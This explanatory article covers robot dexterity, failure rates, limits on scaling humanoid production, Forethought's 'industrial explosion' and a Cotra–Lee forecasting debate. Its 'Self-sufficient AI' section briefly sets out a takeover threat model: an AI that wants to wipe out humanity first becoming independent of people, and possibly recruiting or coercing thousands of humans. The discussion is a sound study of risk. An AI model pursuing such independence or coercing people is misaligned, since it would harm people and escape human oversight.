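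Progress has been most impressive in movement. In a 2019 report, NASA's Valkyrie fell in 10 of 33 runs. Six years later, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements on a real humanoid after learning them in simulation. General-purpose robots could be close if hands improved the same way, but hands touch wet plates, cloth and cables, which are harder to simulate than the hard floors that feet mostly touch. For floors, engineers can cover the likely conditions by varying friction and a few other quantities in simulation.

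In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, interviewer Clara Collier discusses this problem with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures AI abilities, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee points out that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Collier summarises Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels. She adds that other sensors might make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars. For some tasks, such as using a key, cameras have been enough. *Android Dreams* suggests replacing ordinary simulators with ones that learn from millions of hours of robot data, but collecting that data would first require putting thousands of robots to work.

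There is also good evidence, mainly from OpenHLM, that tabletop skills transfer. In that work, a humanoid learned better when its training started from a model for two-armed robots. Levine expects robots to combine skills in new ways once they have learned enough of them. One of his company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and put one back in the bin before folding the other, though nobody had set out to teach it to do that.

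However, these tests cover only a few tasks, and the robots are usually given demonstrations of each. Patel notes that a barista also restocks, fixes the machine and walks between the counter and the till. Returning a T-shirt to a bin takes seconds and uses movements the robot has already learned, so success at it is weak evidence that a robot could work out how to fix a coffee machine.

More human data has improved robots' scores in several studies, but a useful robot needs a very low failure rate. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard. The failure rate has to halve this many times:

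$$\log_2\frac{1\%}{0.01\%} = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6$$

If the failure rate halves once a year, that takes nearly seven years. Robots have sometimes improved much faster. Failures on Generalist's simple tasks fell from 36% to 1% between models announced five months apart, which is about five halvings. But Generalist could practise those tasks, whereas a home robot meets situations that nobody has practised. Levine says researchers don't yet fully know which kinds of data make a robot faster, more robust or better at handling unusual cases.

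The argument that AI will speed up robot research has the least direct evidence so far. The usual objection is that experiments with real robots take time, though teams can shorten some of them by buying more robots. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At three minutes each, these would take 150 hours with one robot, or an hour and a half with 100 robots working in parallel.

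Running many robots at once can't fully test durability. A thousand robots running for two days add up to more than five years of use, but they can't show whether a gear wears out in its third year. Better AI could suggest better designs and tests that wear parts out faster, but some waiting would still be necessary.

### How fast factories could build robots

Even if someone invented a robot that could do most manual work, factories would need time to produce it in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long this would take. They assume that people run the factories with little help from robots or superhuman AI.

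| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security.

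Their first method looks at past emergencies. US fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. For Soviet tanks, the figures were 1.32 and 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. If m is the new yearly factor, the doubling time in months is

$$T = \frac{12\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that rate were multiplied by 1.4, production would double about every seven months, and if it were multiplied by 2.2, about every five. Denain and Rivière imagine that a surge in demand begins at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at wartime rates would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. This estimate could be too low, because a robot that could replace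 most manual workers would attract more money than any of the products in the comparison did. It could also be too high, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

The second method is to look for bottlenecks. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, plus 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

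Parts could run short sooner. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but a humanoid also needs reducers, precision gears that trade a motor's speed for the force to move a joint. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

even if every other customer went without. Tesla's planned line alone would need twice that supply if Optimus used the same parts. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, so better hands and rapid production may compete for the same components. However, reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding.

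Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume the surge in demand, which depends on robots becoming far more useful than they are now.

Current shipments offer a simple way to check such forecasts. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, makers will have shipped a little over 50,000 humanoids this year. The number of doublings from there to 10 million a year is

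$$\log_2\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = \log_2 200 \approx 7.6$$

| If production doubles every | As did | 10 million a year takes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 3.8 years |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 6.4 years |
| 26 months | Falcon 9 launches | About 16 years |
| 98 months | Robot arms, 2022–2025 | About 62 years |

Reaching 10 million by the end of 2030 would therefore require about four more years of the humanoid growth rate that Denain and Rivière call anomalous. Money may not be the main obstacle. Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance that some company or country will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, although only 31 people have answered.

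### The industrial explosion

AI forecasters care about these doubling times because robots could eventually build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, lays out three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might produce about ten times as much as today. Then robots take over the physical work, including making robots. Finally, machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster.

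Forethought estimates that robots could at first double in number in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One estimate compares what a robot costs with what it earns. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night might do three times as much, and expert direction by AI might double that again, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in

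$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years}$$

or five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. A separate estimate from the value of US factories and their output gives a similar answer.

The number of robots would grow faster as they become cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually, the number might double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations can.

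The calculation assumes robots that can do every physical task as well as a person, at about today's prices and without human help. That is far beyond any robot tested so far. It also matters how long they last. If robots would double in a year without any wear, but break down at a steady rate after L years on average, the doubling time becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2 - 1/L}$$

Robots that last five years double in number in about 1.4 years, while robots that last two years take 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months, they break faster than they can replace themselves. Musk has said that Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use, so durability could matter as much to an industrial explosion as dexterity does.

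Forethought expects all this to begin after AI has started to speed up AI research, and to move more slowly at first. A company can copy a new AI model millions of times, but it would take years to build millions of robots, even if the design were perfect.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra asks when AI systems could keep running and growing in number if every human died. They would need robots to mine quartz, make chips, repair power stations and build more robots. This matters to her because an AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would first have to be able to manage without people. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that they will reach it within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that they never will.

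They disagree mainly about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful, and growing production is already adding to the supply of robots that self-sufficient AI would need. She also thinks superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines instead of using ordinary robots, so evidence about humanoids affects only part of her forecast.

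Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would cost too much to keep running. He expects getting from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. That isn't especially slow, since going from 50,000 to 100 million takes 11 doublings, or one every 11 to 22 months. His forecast is much later than Cotra's mostly because he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet.

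Lee also doubts that AI would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

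A drop in the number of people AI still needs is a weaker milestone that may matter sooner. Cotra guesses that the number is tens of millions today. She worries about it falling to thousands, since an AI might be able to recruit or coerce that many. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher because, for example, a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do.

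### Measuring progress over time

For software agents, forecasters often use METR's task-length trend. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each task and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Repeating this with each new model gives a curve that anyone can extend. None of the robotics forecasts above uses a shared curve like that. Brooks tracks events, Denain and Rivière count robots, and Cotra says she would want graphs of how fast robot hands improve and how fast factories make humanoids. Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair. Epoch AI has rated 14 tasks only once, but its ratings could become a trend if someone repeated them by the same rules.

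Task length is also a less reliable measure of difficulty for robots. A robot has folded napkins for 24 hours, but that job repeats one easy task. GPT-6 Astra fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials, though a person can do it in seconds.

The amount of work between human interventions might be a better measure. Brooks considers the intervention rate the key figure for driverless taxis because it determines whether they make money. To measure it for home robots, testers would have to agree on the chores, the homes and what counts as help. Figure's robot, with its 56% success rate, failed about once every 2.3 chores. A robot that did five chores a day and needed help only once in six months, the shorter of Levine's two periods, would fail about once every 900 chores. Figure's robot would have to halve its failure rate between eight and nine times to match that.
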